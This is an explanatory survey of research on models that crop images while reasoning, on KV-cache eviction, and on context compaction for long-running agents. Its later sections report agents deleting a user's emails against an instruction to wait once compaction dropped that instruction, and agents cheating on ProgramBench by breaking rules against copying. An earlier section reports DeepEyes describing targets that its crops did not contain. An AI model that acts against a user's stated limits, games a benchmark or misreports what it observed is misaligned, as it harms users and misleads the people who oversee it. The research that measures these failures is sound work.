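OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, made zooming and cropping part of the model's own written reasoning. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, list its V* score as 95.7 per cent, compared with 66.0 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and 75.4 for Wu and Xie's system. OpenAI did not disclose how o3 worked inside, so other groups tried to reproduce the behaviour in open models. Three of these attempts started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

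- DeepEyes learned by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues reported that its V* score rose from 71.2 to 90.1 per cent.
- Pixel Reasoner first imitated synthetic examples, then trained with a reward designed to encourage visual operations.
- Mini-o3 aimed at longer searches, and its makers built a harder set of questions, VisualProbe, with small targets and many distracting objects.

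*InSight-o3* (2025) instead uses one agent to reason about the question and another to find the image regions that the first describes. The search agent is thus a separate perception component, though the requests it receives contain information about the goal.

Google added Agentic Vision to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. Doshi reported that letting the model run code improved quality by 5 to 10 per cent on most vision benchmarks. Not all of that gain comes from looking more closely, because the code can also draw labels on the image and do arithmetic. According to Doshi, Google trained the model to zoom in on fine details without being asked, but it still needed a prompt to rotate an image. Doshi also says the model makes a multi-step plan before it acts. The written plan could reflect a real comparison of options, or it could be wording that training encouraged.

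OpenAI's guidance for its later models describes cropping as a practical aid for reading small text. The detailed evidence on how training affects which crops a model chooses comes from open models.

### How a reward for the answer trains a crop

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepEyes with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each question. They scored each whole attempt as

reward = accuracy + format + bonus

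The reward's accuracy term depends on the final answer, and its format term penalises badly structured output. The model gets the bonus only if its answer is correct and it zoomed in at least once, so the reward depends on zooming as well as on the outcome. Nobody labels individual crops as good or bad. Training adjusts the probability of every token the model wrote, including the digits of the crop coordinates, and ignores the tokens of the returned images.

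The photograph of four pumps shows how this can teach a model to choose a first crop that helps with the second. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts with two crops each, and the reward is 1 for the right serial number and 0 otherwise. Eight attempts begin with the wide crop that shows which pump has the plate, and all eight succeed. The other eight begin by enlarging a single pump, and four succeed. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58, and each token in a failed attempt gets −1.73. The average advantage is therefore 0.58 for the wide first crop and −0.58 for the single-pump first crop. Training makes the wide crop more likely even though it reveals no digits, so the model learns a multi-step policy.

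This training signal also rewards crops that didn't help. The four lucky attempts get the same advantage of 0.58 as the attempts that began well. An attempt that cropped a blank wall and then guessed the number correctly would get it too. If all 16 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An outcome-only reward can favour good crops only on questions where the crop affects whether the answer is right.

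### A causal audit of six models

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models use the crops they request. The models were DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Thyme, which crops by writing Python code. The five benchmarks were V*, two versions of HR-Bench (with 4K and 8K images), VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Each model could make up to 12 tool calls per question.

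Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels. At the policy level, they compared each model with and without tools offered in the prompt. At the trajectory level, they let the model request crops as usual but replaced each one with a random crop of the same shape from the same picture. At the step level, they replaced a single crop and measured how the model's preference among the answers changed.

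The table below gives the V* results for the policy and trajectory levels. The "forced answer" column comes from another run with random crops, in which the software required the model to answer once it had used all its calls.

| Model | Accuracy without tools | With real crops | With random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls per question, real → random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 1.0 → 1.0 |
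| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 2.1 → 9.1 |

DeepEyes made about one tool call per question, and its accuracy was the same with real crops, random crops or no cropping at all. Thyme's scores hardly changed either, but it rarely made a tool call, so the random crops could have little effect. Cropping sometimes helped much more on other benchmarks. For example, it raised Mini-o3's accuracy on VisualProbe by 21.3 points.

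Part of Mini-o3's fall from 87.8 to 23.6 per cent came from reaching the call limit without answering, so the full drop doesn't measure how much the model depends on its crops. When a crop didn't match the request, the model often detected the mismatch and requested another crop, and it reached the limit in 84.8 per cent of attempts. An attempt that ended there without an answer counted as wrong. Forcing an answer recovered 13 of the 64.2 lost points for Mini-o3, or about a fifth. For Qwen3-VL-8B it recovered 42.6 of 60.7 points, so reaching the limit explains most of that model's fall.

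The remaining 51.2 points overstate the benefit of Mini-o3's real crops, which raised its V* score by only 5.5 points from the 82.3 per cent it reached with no crops. Filling the context with irrelevant crops evidently lowered the score too. The experiment does show that Mini-o3 responds to the crops it receives.

### Calling without looking, looking without planning

For the step-level test, Wang and colleagues stopped the model at a fixed point and read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They defined a gap, g, as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. The visual evidence gain of a crop is

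VEG = g after the real crop − g after a random crop

The text before the crop is the same in both cases, so the difference in g comes from the image. Suppose g is 0.2 before a call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.3 after a random one. The call appears to add 0.5, but a random crop would have added 0.1, so VEG is 0.4.

On V*, DeepEyes's calls raised g by 0.412 on average, but random crops raised it by 0.359, so cropping itself made the model more confident in the correct answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its own calls raised g by 0.200 and random crops by 0.001, so almost all of the effect came from what the cropped image showed.

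Wang and colleagues then sorted attempts into four groups:

- **No call:** the model answered without cropping.
- **Calling without looking:** either g was already above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the attempt had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helped, but the model kept cropping after g had passed 0.95, or it ran into the call limit.
- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

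They give the shares on V* for four of the six models:

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

"Calling without looking" covers both needless checks and crops that fail to help an uncertain model. It accounts for 70.7 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts. In about 65 per cent, the model had already settled on the right answer before its first call, so its crops were mostly needless checks. DeepEyes has a similar rate, 72.8 per cent, but prior confidence accounts for only about 29 points of it. In more than 40 per cent of its attempts, DeepEyes was still below the confidence threshold and the crop did not help.

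The name "looking without planning" can also mislead, because the test is about when to stop. A greedy selector with a good stopping rule would pass it. DeepEyes scores zero in this group because it hardly ever makes a second call. VEG measures a single step, so the wide crop of the four pumps would score about zero, since it doesn't change the model's belief about the serial number. The sorting rule avoids penalising a search that includes such a crop because it uses only the best crop in each attempt.

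Wang and colleagues found that calibrated attempts produced most of the benefit of cropping. These attempts contributed 7.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, more than its overall gain of 6.9, and 3.3 of the 5.5 points Mini-o3 gained. This result follows partly from the method, because VEG is calculated from the correct answer and an attempt counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards that answer. The shares of calibrated attempts are more informative because they measure how often such crops occurred.

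The audit covered only open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The step-level test requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI did not provide for models like o3. Wang and colleagues leave open whether closed models behave the same way. Researchers could use random crops to test any closed model whose tool calls they can intercept.

### Why models learn to crop without looking

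Wang and colleagues hypothesize that outcome-only reward is the cause, since a correct answer receives the same reward whether or not the crop contributed. Testing this would require training runs that differ only in the reward. The hypothesis also can't fully explain the behavior of DeepEyes, which received a bonus for any zoom that accompanied a correct answer. That bonus encouraged the model to crop whether or not it used the result.

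Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, removed that complication by rewarding only correct answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not previously been trained with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. At 21 points during training, they tested each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool. An equal rise in accuracy on both tests means the model has become better at reading the original picture, while a faster rise with the tool means it has become better at using crops.

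Most of the change was in the models' ability to answer without the tool. The tool's effects made up 30 per cent of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so its 22 per cent was not a gain. Ma and colleagues also trained both models with no tool, and the models' final accuracy on the original pictures was nearly the same as after training with the tool (64.4 against 63.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8 against 68.1 for Qwen3-VL). This training evidently consists largely of learning to read the first view better, and some researchers now try to distil the benefits of zooming into a single pass.

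Early in training, access to the tool sometimes led the models to get questions wrong that they could answer without it. This happened less often as training went on, but the models didn't get much better at using crops to solve questions they couldn't answer otherwise. Ma and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL's persistent failures by hand. In 82 of 100 cases where it hadn't cropped, it should have. In 99 cases where it had, 52 crops were in the wrong place, and 37 contained enough evidence but the model still answered wrongly.

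In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models report what is in a crop. They replaced a model's first crop on V* with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it, then checked whether the model's next sentences described the target as being in the crop.

| Model | Reported the target when it was absent | Missed the target when it was present |
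|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the target almost regardless of what the image showed. CodeV rarely reported it, whatever the image showed, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, so that kind of reward does not ensure that a model uses what the crop shows.

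Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training to see when the habit developed. At the start, the model wrongly reported an absent target 51.7 per cent of the time, and by the end it always did. Over the same period, its V* accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent. This supports their explanation that reading the crops mattered less to the model's reward as it became able to answer more of the training questions from the first view.

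Their remedy is to train only on questions where a crop helps the current model. At intervals they measure its accuracy with the whole picture, then with the correct crop added, and select the questions where the crop raises accuracy by a set amount. They also reward the model for answering directly when it can. Accuracy on V* rose from 78.5 to 90.1 per cent, and the model became far better at reporting whether the target was there. The training set also included pictures with the target hidden, for which the right response was that the question couldn't be answered. The crop test measures a similar skill, so the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement on that test.

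### Making the first view insufficient

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Starve to Perceive*, call the problem lazy perception. If a coarse view and some background knowledge are enough for a fairly good score, training has little reason to develop a harder strategy of searching. Their solution, published in May 2026, is to restrict what the model can see at once. The software shrinks every image to a budget of tokens before the model receives it:

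budget = original tokens / 6.25, but at least 169 and at most 1,337

The software crops the original picture before shrinking anything, so a small crop stays sharp. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, the workshop photograph would take about 10,600 tokens, but the budget would be 1,337, so the 12-pixel digits on the pump would shrink to about 4 pixels in the first view. A crop of 640 by 360 pixels would stay at full resolution, but the model would have to find the right crop to read the number.

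The measured benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning is small, although the idea makes sense. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,000 searches under such budgets, then continued with reinforcement learning either with or without the limit. The average benchmark score was 64.59 after training with the limit and 64.48 without it. When they restricted every view to 256 tokens during testing, the scores were 52.35 and 51.54, compared with 45.57 for DeepEyes. Both versions had already learned from budgeted searches, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that earlier stage contributed.

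Mini-o3 reports larger effects from removing parts of its training recipe. The tests used the hardest VisualProbe questions, but the number of turns is an average over correct attempts on the whole VisualProbe test set.

| Training | Accuracy on hard questions | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% | 5.5 |
| Without hard training questions | 35.8% | 4.8 |
| Without protection for unfinished searches | 32.2% | 3.0 |
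| Without demonstrations | 25.4% | 1.0 |

During training, Mini-o3 could take at most six turns. Under outcome-only reward, an attempt that reached this limit would normally score 0. More than 20 per cent of attempts reached it at first, and penalising them taught the model to answer early. Lai, Li and colleagues therefore excluded unfinished attempts from the training updates. The resulting model's performance kept improving when they allowed it up to 32 turns in testing.

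The size of the first view mattered too. With a limit of 2 million pixels per image, the model averaged 6.5 turns and got 48.0 per cent of the hard questions right. With 12 million, it averaged one turn and got 36.1 per cent. This fits the idea that a sharp first view discourages searching, but large images also fill the context window quickly, leaving little room for more crops. Shrinking the images to half a million pixels led to more turns, but accuracy fell to 36.4 per cent because the model more often misread what it saw.

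These results suggest that long searches appear only when the training questions need several looks, the model learns from examples of how to search, and it isn't penalized for running out of turns. The examples had the largest effect, which makes it harder to argue that the search behavior originated from the reward. Lai, Li and colleagues wrote six examples with features such as backtracking, and another model imitated these to produce about 6,000 more for Mini-o3 to learn from before reinforcement learning began.

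Even a long search with backtracking is weak evidence of planning, because a greedy selector that crops the most likely place, finds nothing and moves to the next most likely would produce a similar record. Mini-o3 also does not manage its calls the way a planner that knew the limit would. Wang and colleagues examined 1,528 of its attempts at V* questions and found 20 that reached the call limit. The model did not use its last step to answer in any of the 20. Lai, Li and colleagues raised the limit on turns from 4 to 32 and reported how accuracy changed. To detect lookahead, they would have had to tell the model how many turns it had and check whether its first crop moved, as people's first fixations did when Hoppe and Rothkopf gave them time for a second.

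## Deciding which stored tokens to delete

A language model also makes choices about what it will be able to read later. Its key-value cache, which saves it from recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, grows by the same amount with every token. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × b × L × H × d × n × p

Here b is the number of texts the model processes at once, L the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the number of entries in each key, n the number of tokens and p the bytes per number. The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 heads per layer, 128 entries per key and 2 bytes per number. Storing the keys and values for a text of 131,072 tokens takes 42.9 gigabytes,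 in addition to about 140 gigabytes for the model itself. Each token takes about 328 kilobytes, while the word it stands for takes only a few bytes as text.

A large cache also slows the model down. In *ForesightKV*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many texts of about 32,000 tokens a small model could generate at once on one processor. It could generate 11 with the full cache. Capping the cache at 1,024 tokens per text increased this to 96 and raised total output almost tenfold.

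Eviction keeps the cache under such a cap by deleting entries. Unlike a token that DeepSeek's indexer skips, a deleted entry can't return at a later step, so eviction is a sensing action even though it brings in nothing new. Some of the entry's information may remain in tokens that the model processed while the entry still existed.

### Belady's rule

Computer designers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In 1966 László Bélády, a researcher at IBM, described the best way to manage a small, fast memory: when it is full, remove the item whose next use is furthest ahead. Suppose the memory has two slots and a program asks for A, B, C, A and B in that order. When the program asks for C, Bélády's rule removes B, because A is needed sooner. A common alternative removes the least recently used item, which here is A, so the program has to load A again on its next request.

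| Request | Least recently used | Belady's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | miss | miss |
| B | miss | miss |
| C | miss, remove A | miss, remove B |
| A | miss, remove B | hit |
| B | miss, remove C | miss |
| Total | 5 misses | 4 misses |

When C arrives, the program will use A next and B after that, so Belady's rule removes B. The other rule removes A just before the program uses it.

In an ordinary computer, a miss only causes a delay, because the machine can fetch the item again from slower storage. Some language-model systems also move entries to slower memory and retrieve them when needed. A permanently deleted entry can't be retrieved, so whether it will be useful again matters more than when. A rule for permanent deletion would drop C, which never comes up again, and keep both A and B. In a transformer, entries also vary in how useful they are, since each query spreads its attention over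 every entry instead of requesting one.

Belady's rule requires knowing future requests. A language model's future requests depend on text it hasn't written yet, so any practical method has to predict them.

### Using past attention as a guide

The early methods rely on future attention resembling past attention. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens and the first few, which tend to receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. H2O, from 2023, keeps the entries that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV, from 2024, selects entries using only attention from the last part of the prompt. StreamingLLM is a fixed rule, while the other two are greedy selectors that use an entry's past attention to estimate its worth.

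The assumption fails badly when a model reasons at length. Dong and colleagues found that attention often shifts between related passages, so an entry that the model has ignored for a long time can become important again. They tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model scored 54.6 per cent with its full cache. With a cache budget of 1,024 tokens, it scored 25.2 per cent using H2O and 16.9 per cent using SnapKV.

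### Learning to rank entries

In *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache*, Moschella, Manduchi and Sener (2026) trained small networks to predict future use directly. Each key-value head has its own network, so the 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiments has 112 of them. Each network scores an entry based on its key, value and position, and the system deletes the lowest-scoring entries until the cache fits.

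The training data are texts that the language model has already processed, so the attention that later tokens paid to each entry is on record. For a cache of b entries, the cost of a ranking is the total future attention on everything outside its top b. Adding up this cost over all cache sizes gives

C = Σ r × (future attention to the entry in place r)

Suppose three entries will receive attention of 5, 3 and 1. Ranking them in that order gives a penalty of 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 14, and the reverse order gives 22. The reward is minus the penalty divided by the lowest possible penalty, so the best ranking gets −1 and the reverse gets −1.57. During training, the system adds random noise to the scores to produce several rankings and uses a version of REINFORCE to make the better ones more likely.

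This objective treats entries as independent, which makes the problem much easier. The best 100 entries always include the best 99, so one ranking works for every cache size and there is no need to search over combinations. Moschella and colleagues point out that rewards for real tasks may not have this property. The XOR problem lacks it because the best single look is at C but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can produce both.

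They trained the networks on sequences of about 4,500 tokens and tested them at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks. At every cache size, the learned rankings gave higher accuracy than all the rules they were compared with, including rules that could use attention from the user's question. Scoring the entries adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to read a prompt. Collecting the training records was more demanding, and the records for one of the two data sets filled 1.2 terabytes.

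These networks barely count as learned multi-step policies on the ladder of selectors. They qualify because later events shaped their scores during training and they don't compare possible futures when they run. But the recorded text stays the same whatever they delete, so training provides no information about how one deletion affects the next.

### Deletion as a sequence of decisions

Dong and colleagues' method, also from February 2026, deletes tokens repeatedly while the model writes. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the cache grows to 1,280 before each round of deletion. The system keeps the newest 256 entries, and a small network scores the other 1,024. The system then deletes 256 of the 512 lowest-scoring entries, choosing them at random but with lower-scoring entries more likely to be chosen. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, this method scored 51.7 per cent,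 compared with 46.0 per cent when the system always deleted the 256 lowest-scoring entries.

The network first learns from a procedure called Golden Eviction, which uses hindsight, as Belady's rule does. It divides the later text of a finished piece of reasoning into blocks and finds the average attention that each block gives to each entry. An entry's future score is its highest average in any later block. Suppose one entry receives 0.02 in each of five blocks, and another receives nothing in four blocks and 0.08 in the fifth. The first has the larger total, so Moschella and colleagues' measure would favour it, but Golden Eviction keeps the second. With a budget of 1,024, Golden Eviction raised the model's prediction error on sampled text by 7 per cent, while three rules based on past attention raised it by 27 to 41 per cent.

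These labels come from a model with its full cache. In use, each deletion changes the model's internal state and the set of entries left for the next round. Dong and colleagues therefore treat eviction as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model as a POMDP except that the system can observe the state. The state is the remaining cache, and an action is a choice of entries to keep. They run eight different series of deletions over the same recorded text and use GRPO to favour the better ones. The reward for a series is

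R = −Σ (increase in prediction error)²

where the sum covers only tokens that the full model found fairly easy to predict and that became much harder after the deletions. Many of these are numbers and symbols that the model has to copy or work out from earlier text. In one example, deletion led the model to predict 8520 instead of 2520 as the product of 8, 9, 5 and 7.

The method did far better than rules based on past attention. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 54.5 per cent with 1,024 tokens, while R-KV, a rule that combines recent attention with a penalty for near-duplicates, scored 44.8 with twice as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 51.7 to 54.5 on AIME 2024 and from 40.9 to 42.3 on the 2025 problems, but made almost no difference on a coding benchmark. When the reward penalised errors on all tokens equally,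 the 2024 score fell to 50.6.

Training for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 64 processor-hours, three-quarters of them for reinforcement learning. In a test with Qwen3-4B, choosing which tokens to delete took 2.7 per cent of generation time.

This is a clearer case of a learned multi-step policy, because it is trained on a score for a whole series of deletions. The small gain from that training stage suggests that, at least on these tasks, predicting which entries the model will use matters more than anticipating how deletions interact.

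### Sampling the future before deleting

In October 2026 Bilal and colleagues introduced LORE-KV, which needs no training. It makes its predictions by letting the model begin its answer several times:

1. The model reads the prompt and stores the full cache.
2. It writes four possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the system records their queries.
3. The system estimates how much deleting each entry would change the output of attention for those queries, and for the last 32 tokens of the prompt.
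4. It averages these effects, giving somewhat more weight to continuations it rates as reliable, and keeps the entries with the largest averages. It always keeps the first token and the last 32.
5. It discards the continuations, and the model writes its real answer from the reduced cache.

If an entry has attention weight a and value v, and the output with the full cache is o, deleting the entry changes the output by

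Δo = a / (1 − a) × (v − o)

In the three-token example of soft attention, the weights were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the values were 10, 20 and 30, and the output was about 14.2. Deleting the first token would shift the output by 8.4, the second by 1.9 and the third by 1.6. The third token has little more than a third of the second's weight, but deleting it would shift the output almost as much because its value is further from the weighted average. LORE-KV converts each shift into its effect on the layer's output and squares the size of the result.

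Bilal and colleagues compared LORE-KV with AnDPro, a strong method that relies on queries from the prompt. They measured Qwen2.5-14B's average score on LongBench, a collection of long-input question-answering, summarising and coding tasks. The model scored 49.37 with its full cache.

| Budget (tokens) | AnDPro | LORE-KV | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 45.49 | 48.24 | 2.75 |
| 256 | 47.70 | 49.11 | 1.41 |
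| 512 | 48.69 | 49.33 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 49.25 | 49.44 | 0.19 |

At the smallest budget, LORE-KV recovered about 70 per cent of what AnDPro had lost. AnDPro lost almost nothing at the largest budget, so LORE-KV had little to recover there.

LORE-KV scored much lower than AnDPro on some tasks, even when its average was higher. With Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 128, its LongBench average was 46.27 against AnDPro's 46.06, but it scored 50.17 against 56.34 on one code-completion task. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, it raised the score for tracking variables from 18 to 55 but lowered the score for retrieving several items at once from 74 to 51. At 128,000 tokens, it did better than AnDPro on both.

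LORE-KV is also slow, taking 1.46 to 2.77 times as long per text as AnDPro. It has to sample new continuations for every request, and it copies the cache for each one, so memory use rises before it falls. The method is therefore most useful when the answer is long enough for the later savings to outweigh the initial work.

Most of the benefit came from the first continuation, a rough guess at the next eight tokens, rather than from comparing several. On LongBench with Mistral-7B and a budget of 128, using only queries from the prompt scored 35.87. One continuation raised the score to 39.81, and four raised it to 40.28.

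LORE-KV belongs on the top rung of the ladder because, when it runs, it represents possible later steps and uses them to choose what to delete now. But it is a limited lookahead planner. It generates every continuation with the full cache, so none of them shows what the model would write after a given deletion. It also estimates the effect of deleting each entry separately. It deletes only once, so it has no later deletions to plan for.

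### Lookahead in the service of someone else's goal

LORE-KV is designed to keep the output of attention close to what it would have been with the full cache. Its score contains no term for a correct answer or a satisfied user, so it favours the entries that support the answer the model is about to give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

LORE-KV's choices still depend on the user's goal. If the same document ended with a different question, the model would begin different answers, their queries would attend to different passages, and LORE-KV would keep different entries. It therefore passes the behavioural test for goal-sensitivity, but only because the goal affects it through the model's sampled text.

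Learning to Evict gives the opposite result when the question comes after the document. This kind of transformer computes each token's key and value from that token and earlier ones, so a later question can't change the document's entries or the scores that determine their order.

| Method | Basis for deletion | Place on the ladder | Does a later question affect which parts of the document it favours? |
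|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | position | fixed rule | no |
| SnapKV | attention from the end of the prompt | greedy selector | yes |
| Learning to Evict | learned score for each entry | learned multi-step policy, barely | no |
| ForesightKV | learned score that includes recent attention | learned multi-step policy | it can |
| LORE-KV | effect on sampled continuations | lookahead planner, in a limited sense | yes |

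SnapKV uses the question to decide which tokens to keep, with no lookahead. Learning to Evict instead predicts which tokens will be used later, and its predictions don't depend on the question. An engineer can therefore add prediction to a memory component without giving it a goal for the task's outcome. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that better prediction must bring goals with it, but less so for the whole system, because a memory that preserves the model's upcoming behavior will also preserve whatever aims the model has.

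The separation also depends on the objective the designers choose. Both trained methods reward fidelity to recorded text or attention. Dong and colleagues use correctness only to select the reasoning traces they train on. Moschella and colleagues call future attention a proxy for usefulness and propose adding feedback from the task itself, which could change what the policy deletes. Suppose a model answers correctly only when a misleading sentence is removed from a document. A policy trained for fidelity should keep the sentence, because deleting it would change the output, but a policy trained on correct answers should learn to delete it.

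## Summarising a long context and retrieving from outside it

Deleting cache entries keeps a model's stored data within a limit, but the text can still outgrow the context window. This happens when a language model works for hours as an agent, calling tools and reading the results. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

### How compaction works

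Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, use a typical procedure:

1. The software counts the tokens in the context and starts a compaction when fewer than 10,240 remain of a limit of 64,000 or 80,000.
2. It adds a fixed instruction asking the model to summarise the goal, the work completed, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps.
3. It discards the old context and builds a new one from the developer's standing instructions, the summary and the two latest exchanges with the tools.
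4. The model continues the task. If the context fills up again, the next summary covers the previous summary and everything since.

After the third step, the model's context contains the user's original request only as the summary restates it. The model can't retrieve anything the summary omits unless a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a file on disk.

Li, Hou and colleagues measured how much the summary matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. They tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults to fix in real software. It solved 55.5 per cent of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5 per cent with its own and 49.0 per cent with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B.

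### Training a model to summarise

Writing a summary, like the glimpse network's choice of location, passes all three tests for a sensing action if training rewards the final result. The model can no longer read whatever the summary omits, and the reward depends on what the model does next.

Li, Hou and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to carry out the task. All the tokens it writes share a single reward for completing the task. The researchers did not score the summaries separately, because a hand-designed score might not reflect which details the model will need.

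In their method, a token gets less credit the further it is from the final result. If the software treated each stretch between compactions as a separate attempt, an early summary would get too much credit because it would seem to come just before the result. They therefore multiply the credit by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trained tokens in later stretches and γλ is slightly below 1. For example, if γλ is 0.9999 and N is 20,000, 14 per cent of the credit remains.

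The results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, separate the effect of training the summaries from the effect of practice at working from them:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with compaction during the test | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| With compaction, but no training of the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and training of the summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

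Training the summaries contributed 1.9 of the 6.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 of the 4.9 points gained on Terminal-Bench. The summaries became longer and more detailed when they were included in training, but shorter when they were excluded. Summarising here is a learned multi-step policy, because later results determine which summaries training favours.

A single reward for a whole attempt says little about any one summary, since a later mistake can spoil an attempt that began with a good one. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, therefore add a more direct signal, based on whether the model behaves after compaction as it would have with its full history. The model first continues from the summary. The same model then processes that continuation with the full history in place, and the software compares the probabilities it gives to each token in the two cases. The penalty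 for the summary is

D = Σ KL(p_short ‖ p_full)

where the sum covers the tokens that the model writes before the next compaction. Another part of the method trains the continuation, giving each token an advantage of log(p_full / p_short). If a word has a probability of 0.3 after the summary and would have had 0.6 with the full history, its advantage is 0.69, and training makes it more likely.

Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and a limit of 32,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 58.2 after training on task success alone. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 51.1 per cent, compared with 46.8. The penalty on summaries helped little without the other part of the training, with scores of 56.7 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and 47.9 on SWE-bench Verified.

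This objective is a form of fidelity, like the objectives that trained the eviction networks, and it might protect a user's rules as well as the task. If the model would have refused to delete a file when it had its full history, the objective penalises a summary that leads it to delete the file. But the penalty applies only if the model has occasion to delete the file before the next compaction. The reported results also cover only accuracy and efficiency, not whether the model obeys rules.

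### What summaries leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent may pursue a goal without changing the goal. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction.

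In a larger test, they placed each of 15 constraints in each of 50 contexts of about 100,000 tokens. This gave 750 cases for each compaction method in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. On average, the methods kept 17 per cent of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on longer contexts, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting.

The chat results may overstate the problem. Each chat context joined about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first message could seem out of date by the end, even though it was explicitly meant to apply for the rest of the session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, using unbroken records of agents working on those bugs. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints.

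An agent's task scores may not show this loss. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on three benchmarks of long tasks and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Starting earlier, and so compacting more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it began at 160,000. The researchers used only a few tasks from each benchmark, so they could have missed small effects.

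In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: it must not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the model had instructions from the software to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so there is no obvious way to recover an omitted rule. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The missing rules can't explain why agents began to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

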